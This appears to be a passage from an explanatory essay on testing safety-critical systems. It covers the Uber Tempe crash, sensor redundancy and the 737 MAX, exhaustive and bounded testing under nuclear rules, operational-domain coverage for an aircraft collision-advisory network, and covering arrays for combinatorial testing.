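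Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over in such a situation, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Fortune (2019) reports that its competitor Cruise used two.

This crash required several conditions to coincide, including an unstable classification, delayed braking and an inattentive operator, which is consistent with Haug and colleagues' model. But the condition missing from the software, a pedestrian crossing in the middle of the block, was common. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed this way. Uber had also prepared its operators for jaywalkers. A reviewer could have examined the decisions behind the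 other weaknesses one at a time, without listing their combinations.

The investigation found a different conflict between sensors from the one in the paper. The car, a Volvo, came with a radar-assisted system that warned of collisions and braked automatically. Uber switched it off during tests because its radar signals might interfere with those of Uber's equipment. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, later repeated the Tempe scenario with the same model of Volvo and a moving dummy that pushed a bicycle. With Volvo's braking system on, the car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

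Uber had solved a conflict between two sets of sensors by removing one, which also removed a protection that might have saved Herzberg. After the crash, it changed the frequency of its own radars so that both systems could run. It also revised the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, to allow for jaywalkers, and to brake even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. This was Uber's own assessment of a scenario it already knew, so it shows that this particular fault could be corrected, but not how the software would handle another condition that its designers hadn't listed.

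Extra sensing can help developers find such conditions before anyone is hurt. Dietterich recommends that they record anomalies and near misses as early signs of failures they have not foreseen. In his example, a car must stay two metres away from pedestrians, and a pedestrian who sees it coming jumps out of its way. The car records no problem because it kept its distance, but it would have come too close if the pedestrian had stayed put. To recognise this as a near miss, the system needs information about what the pedestrian did and a model of what would have happened otherwise. Dietterich adds that no method is guaranteed to detect everything new.

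He also follows the engineer Nancy Leveson in treating safety as a control problem, much as Ashby might have done. In this view, the controller includes the company and its regulators as well as the machine, and the disturbances include staff cuts. Uber's decision to remove the second operator was one such disturbance, and counting the car's sensors would not reveal it.

### Faults and disagreements

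Haug and colleagues assume that every component works perfectly. Without that assumption, an added sensor does bring new cases, because it can fail. Suppose each of twenty sensors can fail in two ways, by sticking at its low reading or at its high one. There are then 20 × 2 = 40 possible single faults. The sensors form 190 pairs, and both sensors in a pair can fail in 2 × 2 ways, which gives 760 double faults. Since every sensor is either working, stuck low or stuck high, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, fault patterns in total, including the one in which everything works.

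Any fault can occur in any of the washer's 1,048,576 cases, so testing each fault on its own in every case would take about 42 million runs. But some fault patterns are much more likely than others. If each sensor independently has a one in a thousand chance of being faulty during a given wash, all twenty will work in about 98 per cent of washes, one will be faulty in nearly 2 per cent, and two will be faulty in about one wash in 5,400. Three or more will be faulty in only about one wash in 900,000. A designer who provides for up to two faults therefore handles 801 of the 3.5 billion patterns, and these cover almost every wash.

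A second sensor for the same quantity can also disagree with the first. If one cloudiness sensor indicates clear water and the other indicates dirty water, at least one is wrong, but the machine can't tell which from the readings alone. It needs a rule for that case, such as running a long wash, which takes more time but gets the clothes clean. With three sensors, the machine can follow the majority. The table compares these arrangements, again assuming that each sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the wrong reading.

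| Cloudiness sensors | Response to disagreement | Chance of acting on a wrong reading | Chance of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None possible | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| Two | Use the long wash | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| Three | Follow the majority | About 3 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 330 |

Adding sensors makes it more likely that at least one will be wrong, but much less likely that the machine will act on the error. The two-sensor washer is even slightly less likely than the three-sensor one to act on a wrong reading, because it uses neither reading when the two differ. As a result, it runs the long wash more often than necessary. These figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. If the same detergent residue coats all three, they may be wrong together, and the vote will select a wrong reading.

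### One vane or two on the Boeing 737 MAX

A flight-control function that relied on one sensor contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The function, called MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. Too high an angle makes the wing lose lift. The aircraft had a vane on each side of the nose to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

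With a single vane, MCAS could not distinguish a steep angle from a faulty reading, and the two need opposite responses. The washer had the same problem with light loads, but the consequences here were far worse. In the first accident, on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, Indonesian investigators found that the left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right. The right vane's reading was available on the aircraft throughout and could have exposed the error, but MCAS acted only on the left vane and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

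Boeing revised MCAS to compare the two vanes and not activate if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The comparison does not identify the faulty vane, but this is unnecessary because the pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared the aircraft to return to service in November 2020. The European regulator also asked Boeing to develop a third source for the angle, calculated from other measurements.

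The comparison added new cases. Engineers had to choose how large a difference to permit, since a small limit would switch MCAS off needlessly and a large one would let more errors through. They also had to check how the aircraft handled after a disagreement between the sensors disabled MCAS. Haug and colleagues warn about this kind of extra work, but here it made the aircraft safer.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

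Carmakers still disagree about whether the same reasoning applies to self-driving cars. Tesla began leaving radar out of its new cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras. In August 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued on X that lidar and radar make a car less safe because they can disagree with the cameras, leaving it unclear which to trust. He called this "sensor contention" and said it was why Waymo's robotaxis, which use cameras, lidar and radar, could not drive on highways. Waymo began offering the public freeway rides that November, which contradicted his example, but a car with several kinds of sensor must still handle disagreements between them.

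The question is fair because a moving car has no equivalent of switching MCAS off. If it brakes for every object that any sensor reports, it will sometimes brake hard on an empty road and risk being hit from behind. If it brakes only when all its sensors agree, it will miss whatever any one of them misses. Uber's one-second delay was meant to deal with false alarms, but it removed most of the time left for braking.

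Engineers usually answer that a car doesn't have to choose between its sensors, because it can weight each one by its reliability. Suppose a camera's distance estimates are typically off by four metres and a radar's by one metre, with errors that are independent and equally likely in either direction. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squares of these errors, so the radar counts sixteen times as much as the camera. The combined estimate is then typically off by about 0.97 metres, slightly better than the radar alone. A simple average would typically be off by about 2.1 metres, about twice the radar's error.

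This calculation partly supports both sides. A second sensor improves the result if the designer knows how much to trust it, but a badly combined pair can perform worse than the better sensor alone. The right weights also change with the conditions, because fog or low sun affects a camera much more than a radar. Musk's argument is therefore a sound criticism of poor methods for combining sensors, but it doesn't settle whether good methods exist.

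A car without radar must still handle fog. With cameras alone, it has no disagreement to resolve when they miss something, because it has no other reading to compare with theirs. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A different kind of sensor might have helped in these conditions. The crashes alone don't establish that it would have, since the software must also respond correctly to what the sensor detects, as Uber's did not.

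The Israeli supplier Mobileye has tried to gain the benefit of extra sensors without combining their readings early. It develops one system that can drive using only cameras and another that can drive using only radar and lidar, then combines the two in one car. Engineers can test each system separately, much as they could with the independent inputs in Haug and colleagues' model. If each system missed a hazard once in 10,000 hours, and the misses were independent, both would miss one in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. This estimate again depends on independence, and a pedestrian who behaves in a way that neither development team foresaw could defeat both systems at once.

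Accident statistics have not isolated the effect of the sensors. Waymo reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have on the same streets, but its cars differ from Tesla's in maps, software, operating areas and supervision as well as sensors. A fair comparison would require running the same car on the same roads with and without radar and lidar, and retraining the software for each setup.

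## Can the cases be reduced until all of them can be checked?

A designer can sometimes reduce the number of checks to a manageable one by keeping the inputs from affecting one another. Suppose a washer's weight sensor controls only the amount of water, its cloudiness sensor only the number of rinses and its fabric sensor only the spin. A tester can then check each sensor's two levels separately, which takes 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 checks instead of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. With twenty such sensors, the tester needs 40 checks instead of 1,048,576.

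Partial independence also reduces the number of checks. If the twenty sensors form five blocks of four, and each sensor interacts only with others in its block, each block has 2⁴ = 16 cases. The five blocks need 5 × 16 = 80 checks.

### When inputs count as independent

Inputs that are independent in the machine may still interact in the specification. Suppose a basic wash takes 40 minutes, and a heavy load, dirty water and thick fabric each add 20 minutes. A tester who changes one sensor at a time sees washes of 40 or 60 minutes, all within a 90-minute limit. All six checks pass, but a heavy, dirty load of thick fabric takes 100 minutes and exceeds the limit. A designer could have found this by calculating the total, but only if they knew that the times add.

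Haug and colleagues apply the saving only to sensors. In their formula for independent designs, surrounding conditions still multiply the number of cases, so a washer with twenty independent two-level sensors and three two-level conditions needs 40 × 2³ = 320 checks. With ten such conditions, it needs 40,960. In their example with five sensors and five conditions at five levels each, independence reduces the number of cases from 9,765,625 to 25 × 3,125 = 78,125.

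They write that it "makes no sense" to judge conditions separately in advance, but they don't explain why. Judging them together is a sensible default, because a designer controls how the machine uses its sensors but not how the surroundings act on the machine. But an engineer who knows that room temperature affects only the heating can leave it out of the checks on the spin.

Haug and colleagues acknowledge that someone must still examine how the blocks work together. The amount of extra testing depends on what the blocks pass to one another. If each of the five blocks sends the rest of the washer a single yes-or-no signal, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signals, and 80 + 32 = 112 tests cover everything. If each block passes on all four of its readings, there are 16⁵ = 1,048,576 combinations, and dividing the machine into blocks does not reduce the number of tests.

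Their main example of a system built from blocks is Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, which combines separate radar, missile and other subsystems. They say it has performed reliably despite its complexity. In July 1988, however, the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation concluded that the equipment had worked as designed. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending when the system's data showed it climbing. Testing the subsystems separately could not have exposed this failure, because it arose from the interaction between the crew and the equipment.

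### Separate rules in fuzzy control

Haug and colleagues also cite a technique from fuzzy control, in which a load can count as partly light and partly heavy and the controller blends the instructions of every rule that applies. An ordinary fuzzy rule joins all the inputs with "and", as in "if the load is heavy and the water is dirty, wash for a long time". Five inputs with five levels each need 5⁵ = 3,125 rules. In 1998 the engineers William Combs and James Andrews proposed giving each level of each input its own rule, which reduces the number to 5 × 5 = 25.

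They justified the change with an equivalence in classical logic. "If *p* and *q*, then *r*" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "if *p* then *r*, or if *q* then *r*". But the "or" means only that at least one of the two rules holds, while the controller follows both. If a washer should heat the water for loads that are both thick and dirty, splitting the rule in two makes it heat the water for thick, clean loads as well.

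Adding up the rules' recommendations avoids that mistake. "Thick" and "dirty" could each add one point, and the heater would switch on at two. Critics soon objected in the same journal that the two kinds of rule set are still not interchangeable. To see why, suppose a detergent is made for either cold or warm water, the incoming water is either cold or warm, and the washer should run longer whenever the two don't match. Each type of detergent and each water temperature adds some number of points, and the long wash starts when the total reaches a threshold.

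No choice of points will work. The two mismatched cases together use each of the four contributions once, and so do the two matched cases, so both pairs have the same combined total. But the mismatched pair must total at least twice the threshold, and the matched pair must total less than that. Separate rules therefore cannot express a requirement in which the right response to one input reverses when another input changes. The designer can add a component that compares detergent with temperature and reports a mismatch, but someone then has to check that component's four combinations.

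Haug and colleagues illustrate the technique with a car that can turn right by steering, by braking its right wheels or by speeding up its left ones. The example concerns several actions that achieve the same result. To reduce the cases, a controller would have to judge several readings separately, and the example doesn't show that it can.

### A small component that limits a large one

Another approach leaves the complex system as it is and restricts what it can do. A washer with twenty sensors might have a door lock with its own simple circuit, which releases the door only if the controller requests it, the drum is still and the water level is low. The circuit has three two-level inputs and therefore eight cases, only one of which opens the door. A technician can test all eight in a few minutes. If the circuit's own sensors work and nothing else can release the lock, the controller cannot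 open the door while the drum is full of water in any of its million cases.

Aegis has a limiting component of this kind, although Haug and colleagues describe it for a different purpose. When a ship arrives in a new area, the crew tests whether anything there might make the automatic settings fire a weapon in peacetime. During the test, a hardware cutout called the Fire Inhibit System prevents any launch. A Navy captain they quote says no voltage is available to "light the wick". Nobody needs to verify the targeting software to know that it can't launch a missile while the cutout is on.

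The cutout cannot show that the software will choose the right target once the cutout is off. Similarly, the door lock cannot show that the clothes will come out clean or that the controller will ever signal the door to open. A limiting component also blocks only the harms its designer thought of, and it needs a safe response to fall back on, which a moving car may not have.

Haug and colleagues suggest that testing a system in its actual surroundings "eliminates" the explosion of cases that comes from planning for surroundings in advance. With ten two-level conditions, an on-site test reduces the 1,024 possible combinations to the one present. But the result applies only until a condition changes, and a ship's surroundings change constantly.

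### A nuclear rule that took exhaustive testing literally

Nuclear regulators have addressed the strictest form of this question. A nuclear power plant has several safety channels in case one fails, but if they all run the same software, one defect can disable them all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this a common-cause failure. Its guidance named two design properties that would allow reviewers to set this possibility aside: diversity, meaning the channels differ enough that a single defect is unlikely to affect them all, and testability.

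Under the guidance's definition, a device was testable only if it was so simple that "every possible combination of inputs and every possible sequence of device states are tested", with every output verified. Elks, Deloglos and colleagues (2018), in *Specification of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study*, argue that only extremely simple devices could qualify. They add that the guidance doesn't define a "state", so two engineers could count the same device's states differently.

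The report's example is a program with two modes and six 16-bit variables. It has 2 × (2¹⁶)⁶ = 2⁹⁷ states, or about 1.6 × 10²⁹. (The report gives 5.01 × 10³⁰, which is about thirty times too high.) At one test per nanosecond, trying each state once would take about five trillion years. Even a single decision that depends on 36 yes-or-no conditions would take more than two years to test fully at a thousand tests a second. Testing every sequence is harder still, because there is no limit to how long a sequence can be in a device that runs indefinitely.

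Revision 9 of the NRC's guidance, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), states that digital control systems, apart from a few relatively simple designs, "cannot be fully tested" and that their complexity leads to too many potential failure mechanisms for anyone to know them all. An applicant can still rule out a common-cause failure through testing, diversity within the system, other technical measures, or a qualitative assessment supported by a failure analysis. The applicant can also show that the plant would cope with the failure or that the failure would not contribute significantly to risk.

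The required effort now depends on the consequences of failure. The guidance calls for a more rigorous assessment of the system that shuts down the reactor than of a chiller that cools the control room, because operators have other ways to deal with a warm room. It also identifies connections between systems as a hazard in themselves. Digital upgrades can join functions that used to run on separate equipment, and those functions can then share networks, controllers and power supplies. A tester who counts them as independent blocks may therefore be relying on a separation that the upgrade has removed.

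### The smart sensor

Before that revision, Idaho National Laboratory had researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University examine whether any realistic device could meet the testability standard. They used bounded exhaustive testing, which reduces the list of cases until a tester can run all that remain. This method assumes that the reduction preserves the properties that matter.

The device was a sensor that measures air pressure and temperature. The university had developed it from an autopilot with more than 10,000 hours of flight time, according to *Defining and Characterizing Methods, Tools, and Computing Resources* (Elks, Tantawy and colleagues, 2018). The researchers assumed that testers could read the source code and design documents, and left hardware faults out of the study.

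In *Preliminary Results of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study for Software*, Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) tested two of the sensor's functions. One converts raw readings into a pressure. The other smooths noise by averaging each new pressure with the previous estimate, weighting the new pressure according to how noisy the measurements are.

The smoothing function has five inputs of 32 binary digits each, so there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. The researchers reduced each input to six values: the largest negative and positive numbers it could store, zero, the smallest positive number, 65,535 and a typical value. That left 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, and the sensor ran all of them in 59 minutes.

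The function failed 1,921 of these tests, about a quarter, and the researchers traced the failures to two defects. It didn't check whether it was about to divide by zero or whether a result was too large to store. In one test, two enormous settings of opposite sign cancelled out and made the divisor zero. The number of failing tests is therefore a poor guide to the number of defects. It is also a poor guide to how often the sensor would fail in use, since a barometer is unlikely to encounter numbers near 10³⁸. Autopilots had used the code for years with these defects in it.

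A pass also meant only that the sensor's answer matched the one the testing software calculated from the filter's equations. In one test that passed, the sensor returned a pressure of about −1.1 × 10³⁸ pascals, which followed correctly from absurd inputs. This kind of comparison can't detect a mistake in the equations themselves, however many combinations the tester runs.

Even after reducing the list for the pressure function, the researchers tested only part of it. The function has nine variables with four or five chosen values each, which makes between 262,144 and 1,953,125 combinations. At the sensor's pace of about 210,000 tests a day, testing them all would have taken between one and nine days. Instead, the team spent less than half an hour running 3,663 tests from covering arrays, which are sets of tests that include every combination of values for any small group of inputs.

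The software marked all these tests as passed, but they revealed a third defect. The highest valid raw reading is 16,777,215, and the researchers had included 16,777,216 expecting the function to reject it. They noticed the defect when the function accepted the value and calculated a pressure.

Every reduction of this kind assumes that one value can represent its neighbours. The pressure function applies a correction when the temperature is below 20 °C, so a sensible tester would choose values on both sides of that limit. Suppose a programmer typed 2 °C by mistake. Tests at −40, 20 and 85 °C would all give the right answer, because the correction applies at the lowest temperature and isn't needed at the other two. The function would still be wrong at every temperature from 2 °C to just below 20 °C. Testing every combination of the chosen values would miss the error unless another input shifted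 the calculated temperature into that range.

The team ran 13,411 tests on the two functions. (The report's summary gives about 9,700, which counts only the tests of the smoothing function.) Elks and colleagues saw "strong potential" for such tests to match the evidence from exhaustive testing, but they called the support for this preliminary. They had not tested the sensor's operating system or yet tried their method on versions of the code with planted faults. In a conference paper two years later, Jayakumar, Kuhn and colleagues (2021) still described finding practical tests with a strong technical basis as the nuclear industry's major challenge in this area.

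Testing every case may be more realistic for simpler programs. In *Development of safety-critical software exhaustive testing framework for nuclear power plant*, Lee (2019) automatically generated exhaustive tests for programs built from standard function blocks. The tests cover the program's internal variables as well as its inputs, because both determine the output. They run on a simulated test bed instead of the physical device.

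### Covering the conditions of an aircraft encounter

Aviation regulators have asked for completeness in a different form, starting from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. In an April 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it expects applicants' test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into small cells and examining the data in each, but it doesn't specify how small the cells should be or what level is necessary.

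*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to meet this requirement. The researchers, at the German Aerospace Center, note that an earlier demonstration by EASA and Collins Aerospace used only two categories, the mission pattern and the operating environment, and judged coverage by looking at a chart. They wanted a criterion that a computer could check, so they required every relevant cell to contain at least one test.

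They applied it to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. Five variables describe an encounter:

| Variable | Range | Divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own rate of climb or descent | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Other aircraft's rate of climb or descent | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
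| Time to the closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | Nine possibilities | 9 |

The product is 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. The researchers reduced this to 76,416, but the justifications for the steps differ greatly. The next table separates the steps. The figures of 6,144,000 and about 153,000 follow from the published divisions and limits.

| Step | Cells left | Justification |
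|---|---|---|
| Divide all five variables | 55,296,000 | Choice of cell size |
| Ignore the previous advice | 6,144,000 | Narrower question |
| Keep the other aircraft in level flight | 192,000 | Narrower question |
| Remove altitudes too far away for a conflict | About 153,000 | Physics |
| Remove aircraft that are moving apart | 76,416 | Judgement about danger |

The two steps that narrow the question remove 99.7 per cent of the cells. Stefani and colleagues set the previous advice aside because it doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. The system uses that advice to avoid switching back and forth between instructions, but it can still affect what the system does next, so a test that follows one piece of advice leaves the other eight possibilities in that cell untried. A complete set of tests with the other aircraft in level flight would not show how the system handles one that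 is climbing. An applicant would have to restrict the ODD to level-flying traffic or test the other vertical rates.

The physical argument is sound within those limits. The study defines a conflict as a vertical separation of less than 100 feet at the closest approach. If only one aircraft can change altitude, and by no more than 3,200 feet per minute, then

greatest relevant altitude difference = 100 + 3,200 × *t* ÷ 60 feet

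where *t* is the number of seconds left, and the result can't exceed the 1,500 feet in the ODD. With ten seconds left, the limit is about 633 feet. An aircraft 1,000 feet away cannot come into conflict in that time, so no test of that situation is necessary. From about 26 seconds upwards, the whole altitude range remains relevant.

This step removes about a fifth of the 192,000 cells, but that figure depends on the earlier assumption of level flight. If both aircraft can climb or descend at the maximum rate, they can close the gap twice as fast. The limit at ten seconds then rises to about 1,167 feet, and the whole range becomes relevant from about 13 seconds, so the step removes fewer cells.

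The last step removes half of the remaining cells, but its justification is weaker. Stefani and colleagues treat an encounter as non-critical if the system's own aircraft is below the other and descending, or above it and climbing, because the separation is growing. The separation keeps growing only while the aircraft stays on its path. A faulty system might tell a descending pilot to climb towards the other aircraft, and a test in one of the excluded cells could reveal this. The researchers say they discard no safety-relevant combination, but for these cells that is true only if the system's advice does not create the danger.

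They then compared the cells with data from their earlier simulations. The file had 1.97 million rows, but these fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, an average of about 305 rows per occupied cell. Of the 76,416 cells in the final list, the data covered 2,001, or 2.62 per cent. The low figure shows that a large number of tests can leave most combinations untried. It doesn't count against the system, because nobody had designed those simulations for coverage. The method lists the 74,415 missing cells, which engineers can use to create new scenarios.

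Whether the list needed narrowing depends on how long each test takes. If each simulated encounter took one second, the final list would take about 21 hours on a single computer and the original one about 640 days. If each test were a single calculation by the network and took a millisecond, all 55 million cells would take about 15 hours. Stefani and colleagues kept the study small to make the method easy to follow, and they have not yet demonstrated it on a system with many more variables.

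For such a system, they suggest merging related variables, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, before counting. This works only if the merged levels keep the distinctions that matter, since light freezing rain may be more dangerous to an aircraft than heavy ordinary rain. They also consider leaving out very unlikely combinations, but only if the certification authority agrees. Statistics about which conditions tend to occur together don't by themselves reduce the number of cells, because a rule that requires a test in every cell applies to the rare ones too.

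### One test in each cell

Even complete coverage would not show that VerticalCAS gives good advice throughout its ODD. A cell in the study is 30 feet high, 200 feet per minute wide and one second long, and contains many slightly different encounters. The network might correctly advise a climb when the other aircraft is 25 feet above a cell's lower edge and wrongly advise a descent at 5 feet. One test at 25 feet would mark the whole cell as covered.

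Smaller cells reduce the gaps but multiply the number of cases again. Halving the width of the divisions in the three remaining variables splits each cell into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the final list would grow to roughly 611,000 cells. Each would still contain untested points. To draw a conclusion about all of those points, an engineer needs to know how much the network's output can change within a cell. Proofs about neural networks address that question.

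A cell counts as covered once a scenario has passed through it, even if the system gave the wrong advice. Stefani and colleagues compare this with software testing, where running a faulty line of code reveals the fault only if the fault disturbs the program's internal state and the disturbance reaches an output that someone checks. They therefore describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for their safety case, and propose planting faults in the system to see whether the tests in each region would detect them.

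## How many inputs does it take to trigger a failure?

A failure that depends on a few inputs turns up often, however many other inputs the system has. Suppose a washer has twenty sensors, each with two possible readings, and overflows whenever the load is heavy, the water is dirty and the fabric is thick. Each of these readings occurs in half of the possible cases, so all three occur together in 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one-eighth, of them. The share would be the same with forty sensors. A failure that requires a particular reading from each of the twenty sensors occurs in only one of 1,048,576 cases.

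A tester who picks cases at random has about an 80 per cent chance of finding the first failure within twelve tests. The tester would have to work through half the list, more than 500,000 cases, to have an even chance of finding the second. The number of inputs needed to trigger a failure therefore matters more to a tester than the total number of cases.

Going from ten two-level sensors to twenty multiplies the number of cases by 1,024. But ten sensors form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and each pair has four possible settings, so the number of pair settings rises only from 180 to 760. Testers call a particular setting of *t* inputs, whatever the others are, a *t*-way combination. Even the number of six-way combinations grows only about 185-fold, from 13,440 to roughly 2.5 million. If failures depend on a few inputs at a time, the opportunities for failure grow much more slowly than Haug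 and colleagues' count of cases.

### Counting the conditions behind real failures

Richard Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used bug reports to investigate whether software failures depend on a few inputs. In *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, Kuhn and Reilly (2002) examined 194 reports for the Mozilla web browser and 171 for the Apache web server. They read each description and counted the conditions needed to reproduce the failure. One browser bug left a subscription window blank until the user entered a search term. Opening the window was enough to reveal the bug, so they counted one condition.

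*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) added 329 error reports from a large NASA system that stores and analyses scientific data. It compared these with the earlier results and with a study of medical devices that manufacturers recalled because of software faults. Only 109 of the 342 recall notices contained enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the failure.

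The table shows the share of the failures that a tester could trigger by setting no more than one, two or three inputs. The NASA figures come from the handbook by Kuhn and colleagues, and the single-input figure for medical devices comes from Kuhn's slides in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (2023).

| Software | One input | Up to two | Up to three | Most inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
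| Medical devices | 65% | 97% | 97 to 99% | 4 |
| NASA data system | 67% | 93% | 98% | 6 or fewer |
| Apache server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 6 |
| Mozilla browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 6 |

Kuhn's slides extend the comparison to ten sets of data, including database and network software, and the maximum is still six inputs. In *Our Research Program* he writes that this holds across thousands of failure reports. The share of failures with a single trigger varies widely between programs, but the differences shrink as the number of inputs rises. Most failures depend on one or two inputs, and progressively fewer on three or more, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule.

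Most failures may involve only a few inputs because programmers seldom string many conditions together. A program reaches a faulty line only if the conditions on the way to it hold, such as "pressure below 10" and then "volume above 300". Tutorial slides from SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, compare failure data with 7,685 conditions from if and while statements. In untested software, the number of inputs per fault seems to follow roughly the same distribution as the number of inputs per condition. Testing and use then remove the easy faults first, leaving a larger share of complicated ones.

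The older data don't fit that last point well. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo expected products already in use to have harder bugs than software under development, but the recalled medical devices had simpler ones than the browser or the server. The devices also ran smaller programs, which may explain the difference. Large failures can have simple triggers too. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because it reached a higher horizontal velocity than its predecessor ever had, and a single zero in a database field disabled the network of the warship USS *Yorktown*.

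Testing all pairs of inputs is not enough for critical software. Kuhn and colleagues estimate in the handbook that it may miss 10 to 40 per cent of bugs, or more. NASA's Deep Space 1 mission carried an early AI program that planned the spacecraft's operations without human help. According to Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, testing all pairs found more than 80 per cent of the flaws in the plans it produced, but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interfaces.

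### What bug reports leave out

The maximum of six rests on few reports. The published percentages imply that about one browser bug and six server bugs needed six conditions. The server bugs may have needed fewer, because the people who reported them often listed all their configuration settings, including some that may have been irrelevant. Conversely, Kuhn and Reilly point out that calling one function can set several conditions at once, so a bug they counted as having one trigger may have had several.

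A more serious problem is that failures with many triggers rarely occur. If all cases were equally common, a failure that needed twenty particular two-level settings would appear about once in a million uses. The user might not report it, and a programmer who received the report might be unable to reproduce it. The absence of such failures from bug databases is good evidence that they cause little of the trouble people notice, but much weaker evidence that they don't exist. The developer of a reactor or an aircraft needs to know whether they exist as well as how much trouble they cause.

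Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo claim that testing all combinations of *n* inputs is as good as exhaustive testing only if no failure takes more than *n* inputs to trigger, the software does not depend on complex sequences of events, and each input has a small set of distinct values. The Mars Pathfinder lander did not meet the second condition, because a complicated series of events locked up its critical processes. Inputs with a continuous range, such as temperature, meet the third only if the tester divides them into suitable levels. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they cannot guarantee finding every defect.

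### Fitting every pair into a few tests

A single test covers many combinations. One run of the twenty-sensor washer sets all twenty sensors, so it tests one combination of values for each of the 190 pairs of sensors. A covering array is a set of tests in which every *t*-way combination appears at least once, and a good one has little repetition.

In the simplest example, with three sensors, weight and cloudiness have four combinations, which need four tests. The tester can then add fabric without adding a test by using thin fabric for light, clear loads and heavy, dirty ones, and thick fabric for the other two.

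| Test | Weight | Water | Fabric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | Clear | Thin |
| 2 | Light | Dirty | Thick |
| 3 | Heavy | Clear | Thick |
| 4 | Heavy | Dirty | Thin |

Any two columns now contain all four of their combinations, so four tests cover all the pairs that occur in the eight cases. Four tests can't also cover the pairs for a fourth sensor. That sensor would have to be low in two tests and high in the other two to appear at both levels with light loads and with heavy ones. There are only three ways to split four tests into two pairs, and the existing sensors already use all three.

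A general recipe covers larger numbers of sensors. The tester sets every sensor low in the first test, then sets each sensor high in just over half of the remaining tests, using a different set of tests for each sensor. The next table applies the recipe to ten sensors, A to J, with 0 for low and 1 for high. Each sensor is high in three of the last five tests.

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
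|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two sensors are both low in the first test. Both are high in at least one other test, because two selections of three tests out of five must overlap. The two selections are different but equally large, so each includes a test that the other lacks. Each sensor is therefore high in some test where the other is low. The six tests thus contain every pair of settings, although the ten sensors have 1,024 cases.

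For the twenty-sensor washer, the tester needs one test with every sensor low and seven more in which each sensor is high in a different set of four. Seven tests contain 35 such sets, enough for twenty sensors, and the eight tests together cover all 760 pair settings. At an hour per load, a technician could run them in a day, while testing every combination would take 120 years. In 1973 Gyula Katona and, independently, Daniel Kleitman and Joel Spencer proved that no other arrangement can cover the pairs in fewer tests. Seven tests can cover all the pairs for at most 15 two-level inputs, so twenty sensors need eight.

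Eight loads picked at random would do less well. Each has a three in four chance of missing any given pair setting, so the chance that all eight miss it is (3/4)⁸, or about 10 per cent. On average they would miss about 76 of the 760 pair settings.

The array guarantees only that each pair of settings occurs in some test. That test exposes a fault if the fault appears whenever the two settings coincide and the tester can recognise the wrong result. The array doesn't guarantee that every combination of three settings occurs. Three sets of four tests chosen from the same seven need not share a test, so the washer that overflows on heavy, dirty loads of thick fabric could pass all eight tests.

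### How the number of tests grows

With the same recipe, a few more tests cover many more sensors.

| Tests | Most two-level inputs whose pairs they can cover |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 15 |
| 8 | 35 |
| 9 | 56 |
| 10 | 126 |
| 15 | 3,003 |

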